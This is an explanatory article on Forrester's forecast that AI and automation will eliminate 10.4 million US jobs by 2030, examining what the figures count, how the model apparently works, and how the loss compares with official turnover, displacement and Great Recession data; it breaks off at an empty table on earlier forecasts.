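# Forrester's forecast that AI and automation will eliminate 10.4 million US jobs by 2030

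## What did Forrester forecast, and what do its figures count?

*The Forrester AI Job Impact Forecast, US, 2025–2030* is a report by the American research firm Forrester on how artificial intelligence and other automation will affect US jobs by 2030. J. P. Gownder and Michael O'Grady, who wrote it, expect automation, including AI, to eliminate 6.1% of US jobs, or 10.4 million. They expect AI to strongly change another 20% without eliminating them. Gownder, the lead analyst, argues that this is serious but no "job apocalypse", mainly because replacing workers on a huge scale would sharply raise output per hour worked, and he sees no such rise.

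Forrester Research, of Cambridge, Massachusetts, sells research and advice to companies, mainly to the people who run their technology, marketing, sales and product departments. Research brought in $295.6 million of its $396.9 million in revenue for 2025, consulting $88.2 million and events $13.1 million, according to Daily Research News Online's *Forrester Shrinkage Continues* (2026). Clients get the full text of a forecast like this one and everyone else gets a summary, so the forecast is partly a product and partly an advertisement.

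At Forrester, Gownder studies the future of work as a vice president and principal analyst, and O'Grady is the principal forecast analyst. Their report came out in December 2025, according to a correction in Channel Dive, a trade publication for technology resellers. Forrester publicized it on 13 January 2026 with a press release, *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate* (2026). Non-clients have to piece the forecast together from that release, a blog post by Gownder, his interviews and the few passages journalists have quoted from the report. These sources mostly agree on the figures but agree much less on what the figures count.

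### The headline figures

In the Forrester blog post *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030*, Gownder attributes half of the 10.4 million lost jobs to generative AI, which produces text, code, images or other content. That half includes jobs lost to AI agents, which are generative AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Gownder is a little wary of the term "agent" and calls current products "more agent-ish". Channel Dive reports the exact figure for generative AI as 5.17 million jobs, up from 2.4 million in Forrester's 2023 forecast.

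By Gownder's count, generative AI will strongly influence 20% of jobs, 3.25 times the number lost. In the table below, entries marked "about" are calculated from Forrester's published figures.

| What Forrester counts | Share of US jobs | Number of jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs lost to AI and automation | 6.1% | 10.4 million |
| – to generative AI, including agents | about 3.0% | 5.17 million |
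| – to everything else in the count | about 3.1% | about 5.2 million |
| Jobs strongly influenced by generative AI | 20% | about 34 million |

The forecast covers five years, and Gownder does not want to look further ahead. "Anything that you forecast beyond five years is effectively an impression," he said in an interview for Visionary Marketing's *AI Job Impact in the US*. Forrester has not published how it expects the losses to be spread between 2025 and 2030. They could come at a steady rate or mostly in the last two years and still fit the forecast, so it is hard to check before 2030.

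### Six per cent of jobs, not of job losses

In its press release, Forrester said AI could account for "6% of total US job losses" and gave the number as 10.4 million. Taken literally, this would mean that AI causes six of every hundred job losses in the US by 2030, with the rest due to bankruptcies, recessions, offshoring and other causes. That is a much milder claim than a loss of 6% of all US jobs.

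Plenty of journalists did take it literally. Readers of ITPro's *A new study claims AI will destroy 10.4 million roles* learned that AI would account for around 6% of job losses between 2025 and 2030, and readers of CXM's *Forrester Predicts AI Will Cut 10.4 Million US Jobs by 2030* that it would account for 6.1% of the total. Yet the subheading of the same press release has 6% of *jobs*, and so does Gownder's blog post. The two versions cannot both be right, and it takes one division to find out which is. If 10.4 million is 6.1% of some total, the total is

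10.4 million ÷ 0.061 ≈ 170.5 million.

Forrester rounded both figures, so the true base could be anywhere from about 168 to 173 million. Total US employment, which includes the self-employed as well as employees, is near the middle of that range. It was 170.0 million in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026), and 170.3 million in 2025, according to the bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026). 6.1% of 170.0 million is 10.37 million, which rounds to Forrester's 10.4 million.

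The press release's phrase about job losses is almost certainly a slip made in condensing the report. For the phrase to be correct, Americans would have to lose about 170 million jobs between 2025 and 2030, and that total would have to equal the number of jobs in the country by coincidence. Forrester has not published any such total. Its 2023 forecast is further evidence of a slip. That forecast put the loss to generative AI at 2.4 million jobs, or 1.5%, which implies a base of 160 million, and plainly called the figure a percentage of jobs.

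Misreading the 6.1% as a share of job losses makes AI look like a minor part of normal job turnover. Forrester forecasts that AI and automation will eliminate 6.1% of all US jobs, or about one in sixteen. The figure doesn't measure how many jobs will end for other reasons.

### What besides AI is in the count

The 10.4 million figure also includes jobs lost to other kinds of automation, so it is wrong to attribute the whole total to AI. Gownder told The Register, a technology news site, that he had in mind robotic process automation, business process automation, physical robotics and generative AI, as Çıtak (2026) reports in *Forrester analyst*. Robotic process automation is software that copies what a clerk does on a screen, such as moving figures from an invoice into an accounting program. Business process automation manages a whole procedure, such as the approval of a purchase from request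 to payment. Companies were buying both, as well as industrial robots, long before generative AI was useful to them.

According to the Visionary Marketing interview, the forecast also covers non-generative AI, which sorts, recognises or predicts things without producing new content. Examples include computer vision that helps warehouse machines pick and sort goods, and software that assesses car damage from uploaded photographs, work that people at insurance companies used to do. Humanoid robots play little part in the forecast because Gownder does not expect workplaces to adopt them in significant numbers by 2030.

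In Forrester's forecast, AI accounts for at least 5.17 million of the 10.4 million lost jobs, which is the number Forrester assigns to generative AI. AI accounts for less than the full 10.4 million because some of the remaining 5.2 million losses come from robots and office software that contain no AI. Forrester has not published how those 5.2 million divide, so AI's exact share is not publicly known. Channel Dive attributed all 10.4 million losses to "generative and agentic AI" near the top of its story, but gave the correct figure of 5.17 million further down.

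Roughly half of the job losses Forrester predicts would come from technologies other than generative AI, such as conveyor systems. Faster or slower progress in chatbots and agents would therefore leave much of the forecast unchanged.

### Lost jobs and influenced jobs

Forrester counts a job as lost when the position ends because a machine or software does its work. Landymore's *AI Completely Failing to Boost Productivity, Says Top Analyst* quotes Gownder telling the Register that such jobs are "gone for good, because they've been replaced". For that reason, he hesitates to compare his figure with the 8.7 million jobs lost in the Great Recession, although he still makes the comparison.

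The forecast counts jobs, not people. An employer can eliminate a job by laying off the person who holds it or by not replacing them when they leave. Çıtak reports that, according to Gownder, some companies are already delaying filling vacancies while they find out whether AI can do the work. Ten million lost jobs would therefore mean fewer than ten million layoffs, perhaps far fewer.

An influenced job is one that a person keeps but does differently. When the 2023 edition appeared, TechSpot reported that Forrester defined influence as reshaping, retraining and upskilling existing workers so that generative AI tools become part of their daily work. The 2026 press release uses "augment" for what seems to be the same thing. In the Visionary Marketing interview, Gownder gives the example of a marketer who never signed up to be an AI expert and now cannot do the job without some AI tool. He wrote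 on the Forrester blog that "workflows and tasks aren't jobs," and most of his case against an apocalypse depends on that distinction.

The line between lost and influenced jobs is blurrier in practice than the definitions suggest. Suppose a company installs software that answers a fifth of the customer questions its ten-person support team handles. If the company keeps all ten people and gives them harder questions, it has ten influenced jobs. If it lets two people go, it has two lost jobs and eight influenced ones. The software does the same share of the tasks in both cases, so the outcome depends on what the employer decides and how many customers call. Forecasting lost jobs therefore requires assumptions about those decisions, however good the information about the technology is.

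Both can also happen within one occupation. The press release names junior staff, software developers and customer service representatives as the people under most pressure. But Gownder separates junior developers, whose basic code an AI system now writes well, from the senior developers who design whole systems and whom he still considers essential.

The ratio of 3.25 influenced jobs to each lost one compares jobs reshaped by generative AI with jobs lost to all kinds of automation, including robots. Counting only generative AI on both sides gives 34 million influenced jobs and 5.17 million lost ones, a ratio of about 6.6. The 2023 edition's figures (11.08 million influenced, 2.4 million lost) cover only generative AI and give a ratio of 4.6, so the like-for-like ratio has risen, which the 3.25 figure obscures. On Forrester's own numbers, then, generative AI has come to look more like a tool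 for workers and less like a substitute for them, even though the forecast of jobs lost to it has more than doubled.

In the blog post, Gownder calls the 20% "a nearly fourfold increase" on the 2023 forecast, but it is about three times the 6.9% influenced share that Forrester published that year. He may be comparing only *strongly* influenced jobs in both editions. Forrester has not said publicly where strong influence begins, and almost any office job could count if the threshold were low enough. The 20% is therefore less clearly defined than the 6.1%, which counts jobs eliminated by 2030.

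### Gross losses and net change

A gross figure for job losses counts only the jobs that end, while a net figure also takes into account the jobs that employers create in the same period. The official US projections are net. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects total employment to grow by 5.9 million between 2025 and 2035, even though it expects office and administrative occupations to shrink by 752,100. Forrester's forecast could come true alongside that growth if employers create enough new jobs to offset the 10.4 million and any other losses.

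The 10.4 million appears to be a gross figure. The interviewer for Visionary Marketing called it "a 6% net job loss", but none of the remarks quoted from Gownder contain those words. In that interview and on the blog, Gownder describes jobs that machines replace and doesn't mention subtracting new ones. ITPro reports him adding that new roles will replace many of those lost, which would be an odd thing to add if the figure already allowed for them. The firm's 2022 forecast, Forrester's *Automation Will Take 11 Million US Jobs By 2032*, gave the loss first in its headline and then said that new job growth would largely offset it, which suggests that the firm usually reports the two separately.

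This evidence makes it much more likely that the 10.4 million is a gross figure, which counts jobs lost without subtracting jobs created. In 2022 Forrester said publicly that job creation would offset most of the loss. It has given no public number for job creation in the new forecast, though the version for clients may include one. The public material doesn't show whether Gownder and O'Grady expect more or fewer Americans to be working in 2030, so a headline saying the US will have 10.4 million fewer jobs claims more than they did.

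Forrester advises employers to invest in the staff they have and teach them to use AI well. It also warns them not to cut jobs before a working system can do the work, because nine in ten of the clients who ask how to replace laid-off staff with AI have no mature application ready. Gownder estimates that building one takes 18 to 24 months, if it works at all. He suggests starting with AIQ, or "artificial intelligence quotient", a measure of how ready employees are to use AI. *Forrester's AIQ Reveals Severe Gaps In Employee Readiness For AI* lists Gownder as its creator, and Forrester offers the assessment to its clients.

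## How did Forrester arrive at 10.4 million?

Forrester has not published the model behind its forecast, but Gownder has described it in outline. He and O'Grady compared the skills and tasks in each occupation on a list with what AI can do now and what they expect it to do in the next few years. Where the overlap is large, "we predict more job loss", he told Visionary Marketing. This explains why the forecast is worse for some occupations than others, but not why the total is 10.4 million, for which there is much less public evidence.

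### The list of occupations

The occupations come from O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free database of the tasks, skills and knowledge involved in each kind of job in the US. It has detailed profiles of 923 occupations and more than 19,000 task statements. Researchers who study AI and jobs usually start with O\*NET. In *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, a review for the database's managers, Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026) found that 16 of 19 leading studies used it.

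The Labor Department's Employment and Training Administration sponsors the O\*NET database through a grant to the North Carolina Department of Commerce. The Visionary Marketing article mistakenly credits it to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, another part of the department. The mistake is easy to make because the bureau has its own list of about 830 occupations and estimates the number of jobs in each, according to its *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics Frequently Asked Questions*. O\*NET describes work but doesn't count jobs, so anyone forecasting job losses in millions has to combine it with a source that does. The "over 800" job categories in the interview sound more like the bureau's list than like O\*NET's 923.

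Forrester certainly combined the two in the past. In 2021 it sent *Future Jobs*, its forecast for Australia, to a parliamentary inquiry in New South Wales, which put it online. The endnotes describe the US model Forrester used at the time. The analysts took O\*NET, the bureau's figures and automation-risk scores by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. They sorted more than 800 occupations into 12 "personas" with similar skills. For each persona they estimated how much of the work machines could take over, drew up a timeline, and calculated the jobs lost and created.

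The personas differed widely in the Australian results. "Cubicle workers", such as receptionists, bookkeepers and office clerks, would lose 63% of their jobs to automation by 2030 and gain 5% in new ones, because their tasks are repetitive and need little context. "Human-touch workers", such as nurses and hairdressers, would lose 8% and gain 25%. The endnotes contain no formula for converting a persona's automation potential into a figure like 63%. The analysts "estimated" it, probably with a good deal of judgment. Forrester has not said publicly whether the 2026 edition still uses the personas or the Oxford scores.

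### Ease of automation and generative AI influence

Forrester's 2023 edition separated the jobs generative AI would eliminate from those it would change by rating each job on how easy it is to automate and how much generative AI influences it. Jobs that rate high on both, including technical writers, proofreaders, copywriters and social science research assistants, are "more likely to be lost", according to passages quoted in BigDATAwire's *GenAI and the Future of Work* (2023). Editors, authors, poets and lyricists also rate high on influence but are harder to automate, so Forrester expected AI to change these jobs rather than eliminate them.

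Proofreaders and editors both work on text, so a language model can help with much of what either does. A proofreader mostly checks text against known rules. An editor does some of that too, but also decides what a piece should be about and persuades the author to make cuts. Forrester's public material doesn't explain the ratings job by job, but a difference of this kind would account for them.

Workers rank differently on the two scales. In the 2023 edition, influence was 2.7% for workers with only a high school diploma and 16% to 21% for those with degrees, according to Techopedia's *Generative AI “will replace 2.5 million jobs in the U.S. by 2030”*. Influence rose with pay but then fell among well-paid managers, whose work depends on judgment, empathy and leadership. The heaviest forecast losses, however, were in office and administrative jobs with middling wages. A lawyer could therefore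 be far more "influenced" than an office clerk but far less likely to lose their job.

### The jobs under most pressure

The press release names junior staff, software developers and customer service representatives. But in 2023 Forrester had grouped computer programmers with editors and authors, whose work it expected to change but not disappear, according to Voicebot's *What Jobs Are Most at Risk From Generative AI Automation [Charts]* (2023). Gownder worries about junior developers because AI can now write the basic code they produce. Other junior staff are vulnerable because they spend much of their time on spreadsheets and presentations.

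Customer service has faced automation for longer. Call centers began automating with recorded menus ("press 1 for billing"), and newer systems can handle much more of a conversation. Gownder also mentions technical writers, web content writers, and insurance underwriters, who were already on Forrester's list of exposed occupations in 2021.

Forrester expects physical work to be automated mainly by specialized machines, such as warehouse sorters and experimental robots that lay bricks or pour cement. It expects humanoid robots to play little part before 2030 because, according to the interview, the physical world is too varied and unpredictable. A company can arrange a warehouse around a sorting machine, but a humanoid has to work in a space arranged for people.

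### From exposure to lost jobs

Economists use the word *exposure* for the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or speed up, whether or not any employer uses it. Comparing O\*NET with AI's abilities gives a measure of exposure. To forecast job losses from exposure, a forecaster also has to estimate how many employers will adopt the technology by the forecast date, and how many of those will cut jobs instead of producing more with the same staff.

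Here is an invented example. An occupation has 100,000 jobs, and AI could do 40% of the work. By 2030 employers have adopted AI for half of that 40%. They turn 30% of the labor they save into job cuts:

100,000 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 6,000 jobs, or 6%.

In this example, AI does the work of 20,000 people, but only 6,000 jobs are eliminated. The other 14,000 people produce more, improve service, or do work that nobody had done before.

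The answer is close to Forrester's 6.1%, but that isn't evidence that Forrester used these inputs. Many other combinations also give 6%, such as 20% of the work, 60% adoption and 50% turned into cuts, so nobody can work out the assumptions from the headline figure.

If technology and adoption stay the same, doubling the share of saved labor that employers turn into cuts to 60% raises the occupation's losses to 12,000 jobs, while halving it to 15% lowers them to 3,000. In an economy of 170 million jobs, the equivalent losses would be 20.4 million and 5.1 million. Smaller errors also matter if they are all in the same direction. Raising each of the three percentages by a quarter, to 50%, 62.5% and 37.5%, increases the loss to 11.7%, nearly twice the original.

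The estimate also depends on whether the forecaster multiplies averages or calculates losses occupation by occupation. Suppose the 100,000 jobs are split evenly between two occupations. In the first, AI can do 80% of the work, adoption is 80%, and employers turn half the savings into job cuts, so 16,000 jobs go. In the second, adoption is 20% and the share of savings turned into cuts is 10%, but AI can do none of the work, so no jobs go. The averages across both are still 40%, 50% and 30%. Multiplying them gives a loss of 6,000 jobs, but the true loss is 16,000. Losses are larger when exposure, adoption and cuts are all high in the same occupations, which is a good reason to use a database as detailed as O\*NET.

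None of the three percentages is easy to estimate, and the last two are harder than the first. Adoption depends partly on time. If a working application takes up to two years to build, as Gownder estimates, many projects that start after 2028 will come too late to affect the count at the end of 2030. Adoption also depends on nontechnical barriers, such as a law that requires a licensed person to sign, or customers who insist on talking to a human. SHRM, the American association of human resources managers, surveyed more than 20,000 US workers about such barriers in spring 2025 for *Automation, Generative AI, and Job Displacement Risk in U.S. Employment*. Whether employers then cut jobs depends a lot on demand. A firm whose customers buy much more when the price falls may need all its staff even after AI takes over much of their work.

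### How researchers measure exposure in the open

Academic researchers and some consultancies publish their methods in enough detail for others to criticize them. Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), the famous early example, rated whole occupations instead of adding up scores for separate tasks, and found that 47% of US jobs were at risk of automation. Newspapers turned this into a prediction that half of all jobs would go. The study gave no date for any job losses, and one of the two researchers later protested that "all we showed is that the potential scope of automation is vast" (quoted in TechFinitive's *Is AI coming for your job?*).

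Ten years later, Eloundou and colleagues (2023), researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, assessed individual tasks. They counted a task as exposed if a system built on a GPT language model could cut the time a person needs for it by at least half. Human raters and GPT-4 applied this test to O\*NET's tasks, and the researchers combined the ratings into three scores for each occupation, as Putka and colleagues explain. The strict score counts only tasks where the chatbot alone is enough. The middle score adds half credit for tasks that would need extra software, and the generous score gives those tasks full credit.

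An occupation's exposure depends heavily on which score is used. In an imaginary occupation with ten equally important tasks, suppose a chatbot alone halves the time for two tasks, and extra software would do the same for four more. Exposure is then 20% on the strict score, 40% on the middle one and 60% on the generous one. Techopedia quotes the headline result, that language models could affect at least a tenth of tasks for about 80% of US workers, and at least half for about 19%.

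These ratings are opinions about what AI could do, but some newer studies use records of what people do with it. Handa and colleagues (2025) and Appel and colleagues (2026) analyzed conversations with Claude, and Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) analyzed conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Shao and colleagues (2025) also used ratings, but collected them from workers as well as AI experts. The table summarizes the four methods as Putka and colleagues describe them.

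| Study | Evidence | What the study measures for each occupation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handa and colleagues | Millions of Claude conversations, matched to O\*NET tasks | The share of its tasks that turn up in the conversations |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | Copilot conversations, matched to 332 broader work activities | The share of its activities that turn up, adjusted for how well and how fully the AI helps |
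| Appel and colleagues | Claude conversations, with estimates of success and of working time | How much of the working day goes on tasks at which Claude succeeds |
| Shao and colleagues | Ratings of 844 O\*NET tasks | Where workers want automation, and how much human involvement experts think the tasks still need |

Evidence of real use is clearly better than guesses about ability, but it doesn't forecast job losses. The researchers sort conversations by task, not by who is typing. Accounting tasks could score highly because accountants use Claude to work faster, or because shop owners use it instead of paying an accountant. Only the second use threatens accountants' jobs, but both produce the same score. To find out whether high scores go with falling employment, researchers need job data. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) used such data in *Rethinking Automation Risk* to compare the Frey–Osborne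 and Copilot scores with what happened to US occupations between 2019 and 2024.

Putka and colleagues have other doubts about exposure scores, some of which also apply to Forrester. People who know a job well often know little about AI, and people who know AI well often know little about the job. Averaging many ratings removes individual quirks but not a blind spot that all the raters share. Records of chatbot use miss other kinds of AI. Nearly all the studies treat a job as a sum of tasks, which leaves out how the tasks depend on each other and activities such as helping a colleague. Putka and colleagues expect AI to affect these aspects of work less, so they suspect that the research has overstated how far AI can automate or assist with whole jobs.

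The published method most like Forrester's is in *The Fearless Future* (2025), by the accounting and consulting firm PwC. It also uses two scales, exposure to AI and complementarity, which means how far AI supports the person in the job instead of replacing them. Both run from 0 to 1. An occupation above 0.5 on both, such as surgeon or judge, counts as "augmented". One above 0.5 on exposure and below 0.5 on complementarity, such as telemarketer, counts as "automated". The 0.5 cut-off is fairly arbitrary, but anyone can move it and see which occupations change category, whereas only people inside Forrester can do this with its forecast.

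### What outsiders cannot check

The biggest gap in what Forrester has made public is how it expects AI adoption to progress. Its 2023 forecast for generative AI gave a starting figure of 90,000 jobs lost that year and an end figure of 2.4 million by 2030. For the new forecast, it has made public only the end figure. It also has not made public its assumptions about what AI will be able to do by 2030, although the forecast depends on "projected" abilities as well as current ones.

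Forrester hasn't published an error range for the 10.4 million figure either. In the invented example above, changing one assumption from half to twice its original value moved the result from 3% to 12%. Forrester's uncertainty may be smaller. Without a low and a high case, readers can't tell whether Gownder and O'Grady would be surprised by 7 million lost jobs, or by 15 million.

In 2022 Forrester forecast 9.6 million new jobs against 11 million lost, but it has not published a figure for new jobs in the latest forecast either. Outsiders can buy some older reports. The US report that sets out the 12 personas costs $1,495, according to Forrester.

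Forrester also sells advice on how to respond to forecasts like this one. Its blog post announcing the figures ends by inviting readers to book a guidance session. Before AIQ, the firm recommended a "robotics quotient" in its 2021 and 2023 reports. A forecast in which AI changes many more jobs than it eliminates suits a company that helps employers prepare their staff for AI. But Forrester might have sold just as much advice with a scarier number, so this is weak evidence of bias in either direction. Its commercial interest is a better reason to want Forrester to publish its adoption and job-cut assumptions, since it chose them and nobody outside the firm can rerun the model with different ones.

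## How large is a loss of 10.4 million jobs?

A loss of 10.4 million jobs is about 173,000 a month if spread evenly over the 60 months from the end of 2025 to the end of 2030, or about 144,000 a month if "2025–2030" means six full calendar years. Employers added a net average of 86,000 jobs a month in 2026 and 9,700 a month in 2025, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026). Both monthly loss figures are larger than these net gains, but net gains don't show the millions of jobs lost and created in the same period.

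### The forecast against ordinary turnover

Forrester's forecast can look trivial or very large, depending on which of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measures of turnover it is compared with. The last two columns show Forrester's losses, at each monthly rate, as a share of the bureau's figure for a period of the same length.

| What the bureau counts | Latest figure | At 173,000 a month | At 144,000 a month |
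| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All separations | 5.2 million a month | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Layoffs and discharges | 1.6 million a month | 11% | 9% |
| Gross job losses at private employers | 7.29 million a quarter | 7.1% | 5.9% |
| Gross job gains at private employers | 7.38 million a quarter | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| Displaced workers | 7.4 million in three years | 84% | 70% |

The monthly figures are for October 2026 and come from webindia123's *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October* (2026). A separation is any end to a person's employment, and 3.3 million of October's 5.2 million separations were people quitting. Most separations don't end a job. If a nurse quits and the hospital hires another, there is one separation but no job is lost. Separations can even fall when times are bad, because people hold on to their jobs. Private-sector separations fell by 7.3% between late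 2007 and early 2009, during a severe recession, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment dynamics during and after the 2007–2009 recession* (2011).

Layoffs and discharges are closer to what Forrester means, but they include people fired for cause and seasonal staff whose contracts end, according to the definitions in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2025). They also vary a lot for reasons unrelated to AI. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that October's total was 324,000 lower than a year earlier, which left the layoff rate at 1%, near its historic low. That change is nearly twice Forrester's monthly loss of 173,000 jobs, so that many extra layoffs could occur each month for quite a while before anyone could detect them in this series.

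The quarterly figures count jobs, not people, and come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026), which draws on the unemployment insurance records of 9.5 million private workplaces. Gross job losses are the total decrease in jobs at workplaces that shrank or closed during the quarter, and gross job gains are the total increase at those that grew or opened. Gross job losses are the nearest official equivalent of Forrester's count, but they have a big gap because the bureau looks only at each workplace's total. If a bank branch replaces ten clerks with software and hires ten advisers, Forrester would count ten lost jobs and the bureau none. The series also leaves out government and the self-employed.

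Private employers shed 30.1 million jobs in this gross sense during 2025. At that pace they would shed about 150 million in five years or 180 million in six, and 10.4 million is 6.9% of the first total and 5.8% of the second. The press release's mistaken phrase "6% of total US job losses" is therefore roughly right on this measure. The coincidence arises because private employers shed about 5.5% of their jobs every quarter, so losses over four and a half years equal total private employment.

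Displaced workers, in the last row of the table, are people who lost a job because their workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished their position or shift. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), there were 7.4 million of them from 2023 to 2025, or about 206,000 a month. That is far fewer than the roughly 58 million layoffs and discharges that would occur in three years at October's rate. The displaced-worker count leaves out seasonal workers and people fired for cause, counts each person once, and relies on people remembering job losses up to three years back.

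If every job loss in Forrester's forecast displaced a worker and added to current displacement, the number of displaced workers would rise by 84%. This is an upper limit, because some jobs will disappear when people leave and aren't replaced, and normal turnover already includes some losses to older kinds of automation. Still, this comparison is more useful for workers than the 3.3% of separations, because most separations are voluntary.

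### The Great Recession comparison

Forrester compares its forecast with the 8.7 million jobs lost in the Great Recession, which began in December 2007, to give "a sense of the magnitude". Gownder adds that the numbers "aren't directly comparable", because recession losses are cyclical and losses to AI are permanent. A more basic problem, which he doesn't mention, is that the 8.7 million is a net fall in employment, while his own figure is apparently gross.

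The 8.7 million is the net fall in nonfarm payroll jobs between January 2008 and February 2010 (Cedeño, 2018, *How did employment fare a decade after its 2008 peak?*). The average loss was 348,000 jobs a month, twice Forrester's rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2011) put the average for the worst six months at 712,000.

Measured by gross job losses, the recession was much bigger than the forecast. Private employers cut 8.5 million jobs in the first quarter of 2009 alone, nearly as many as the net loss over the whole recession. Just before the recession, they were already cutting 7.4 million a quarter, but private employment was still growing because they were also creating 7.7 million. By early 2009, job creation had fallen by 1.9 million a quarter, to 5.8 million, while job losses had risen by 1.1 million. The drop in job creation therefore reduced employment more than the extra job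 cuts did.

A fairer comparison is therefore with the *extra* gross job losses the recession caused, which peaked at about 1.1 million a quarter. Forrester's forecast averages 520,000 a quarter, a little under half that peak, for 20 quarters. On this view, AI and automation would add job losses more slowly than the recession did, but for much longer. The harm would depend, as it did in the recession, on how many new jobs employers were creating.

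The comparison also ignores growth in the workforce. Total employment in the household survey, which includes the self-employed, fell by 8.6 million in the Great Recession, or almost 6%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Forrester's 10.4 million is 6.1% of today's jobs. Headlines saying that AI will destroy more jobs than the recession did are correct about the totals, but the two losses are about equal as shares of employment. ITPro also mistakenly described the 8.7 million as people out of work, when more than 15 million Americans were unemployed in late 2009.

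### Permanent for the job or for the worker?

Gownder calls job losses to AI "structural and permanent", meaning that the employer has found another way to do the work and will not need the job again. A cyclical loss happens when customers stop buying, and the job may return when they start again.

Recessions mix temporary and lasting job losses. Cedeño shows that manufacturing employment fell by 2.9 million between August 2004 and March 2010, and in January 2018 it was still 1.8 million below its earlier peak. Total employment had recovered by May 2014, largely because other industries grew. Education and health services added 861,000 jobs even while the total was falling. Cedeño also notes that manufacturing job losses tend to speed up in downturns. If employers also speed up office automation in downturns, a good part of Forrester's 10.4 million jobs could disappear in a single bad year,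 and those losses would be hard to distinguish from ordinary recession layoffs.

A job can also disappear for good while the person who held it finds another. The bureau checks how often this happens by adding questions about displacement to its monthly survey of about 60,000 households every second January. It reports in most detail on people who had held the lost job for at least three years. In the latest edition, from January 2026, there were 3.3 million of them, of whom 66.1% were working again, 18.3% were unemployed and 15.7% had stopped looking for work or retired. Some had lost their jobs only weeks before, so the share who eventually find work is presumably higher.

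The re-employment rate fell sharply with age. It was 72.9% for people aged 25 to 54, 57.3% for those aged 55 to 64, and 38.6% for those 65 and over.

Many of the new jobs paid less. Among people who moved from one full-time job to another, about 49% were earning at least as much as before, down from 62% two years earlier. The 2026 result is close to that of the recession, when 55% of those who had found work by January 2010 were earning less than before, according to CBS News' *Jobs Non-Newsflash*. Unemployment was far lower this time, but employers had added hardly any jobs in 2025, which may have left displaced workers with few offers to choose from.

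People whose employer abolished their position or shift are the closest match for the job losses Forrester forecasts. In January 2024, 57.9% of them were working again, compared with about 70% of those who lost jobs to closures or a lack of work, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2024). Age may explain part of the gap, since abolished positions were more common among workers aged 55 to 64. The number of long-tenured workers who lost jobs this way rose from 967,000 to nearly 1.5 million between the two surveys. The bureau doesn't ask whether software or a machine took over the work, so the increase can't be attributed to AI.

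The state of the job market matters even more than the reason for the loss. The re-employment rate for long-tenured workers who had lost their jobs fell from 67% in January 2008 to 49% in January 2010, the lowest since the series began in 1984, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). It was still only 56% in January 2012 (BLS, *Worker Displacement*, 2012) and reached 70% after a long expansion (BLS, *Seventy percent of workers displaced from 2017 to 2019 were reemployed*, 2020).

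Suppose that every job lost in the forecast displaces one worker. At 173,000 a month, 6.2 million people would be displaced in three years. At the end of that period, about 2.1 million of them would be without work at the January 2026 re-employment rate, or 3.2 million at the January 2010 rate.

The harm can also outlast the search for a new job. Davis and von Wachter (2011, summarized in WorkRise 2020) found that permanent layoffs lower people's later incomes, especially when the layoffs come in a downturn, and that some people leave the labor force for good. Guvenen and colleagues (2017, also summarized in WorkRise 2020) found, using data from 1978 to 2010, that long spells out of work cost the lowest earners and the top 5% the most.

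None of these surveys covers the people who lose out when an employer stops filling a job. Nobody is displaced, but a graduate who would have been hired has to look elsewhere. If many of the 10.4 million jobs are lost this way, displacement figures will understate the harm, and more of it will fall on people at the start of their careers.

### The same loss with rising or falling employment

Private employers shed 7.25 million jobs in the last quarter of 2025 and 7.29 million in the first quarter of 2026. Gross gains fell from 7.86 million to 7.38 million, so net growth fell from 609,000 jobs to 88,000. Net growth is a small difference between two large numbers. An extra loss of 520,000 jobs a quarter is only 7% of gross losses, but it would have erased most of the growth in the 2025 quarter and turned the growth in the 2026 quarter into a fall of 432,000.

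The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that total employment will grow from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035, an increase of 3.5%, compared with 10.9% in the previous decade. If half of that growth comes by 2030, employment will be about 173.3 million that year. The table shows how many new jobs it would take to reach that level if Forrester is right about the losses, along with two worse outcomes. "New jobs" here means jobs beyond those that make up for all other losses.

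| Jobs lost to AI and automation by 2030 | New jobs by 2030 | Net job change | Total employment in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10.4 million | 13.4 million | +3.0 million | 173.3 million |
| 10.4 million | 10.4 million | 0 | 170.3 million |
| 10.4 million | 7.4 million | –3.0 million | 167.3 million |

Forrester's forecast is compatible with all three rows. The bureau's projection is compatible with the first, but is weak evidence for it. The bureau says it generally adjusts conservatively for new technologies, for example when there is convincing evidence of a long-term structural change. It also advises readers to focus more on the direction and relative size of its projected changes than on the exact numbers. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) cites reports that attribute slower job growth partly to a steep drop in immigration, so the slowdown is not a sign that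 the bureau expects mass automation.

The bureau expects AI to create jobs as well as limit them. It projects 926,700 more jobs in professional, scientific and technical services, partly because of demand for AI systems and advice about them. It also projects 7.3% growth in computer and mathematical occupations, which include the software developers Forrester considers to be under pressure. It expects health care and social assistance to add over 2.2 million jobs, mostly because the population is aging, but these would be little help to displaced bookkeepers who can't or won't retrain for them.

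The two outlooks are hardest to reconcile on office and administrative work. The bureau projects a net fall of 752,100 jobs there, only 4.0% over ten years. In 2023, Forrester expected its heaviest losses in this group, and it hasn't published a newer breakdown. If even a quarter of the 10.4 million were office and administrative jobs, 2.6 million would go by 2030. For the bureau to be right, employers would have to create about 1.8 million new jobs of the same kind, which seems unlikely.

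## How accurate were Forrester's earlier job forecasts?

Forrester has forecast job losses from automation since 2015, so there is a decade of older forecasts to check. Gownder wrote the first and also worked on the 2022 and 2023 editions. A dash in the table means Forrester has given no public figure.

| Published | Deadline | Jobs lost | Jobs created | Net change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
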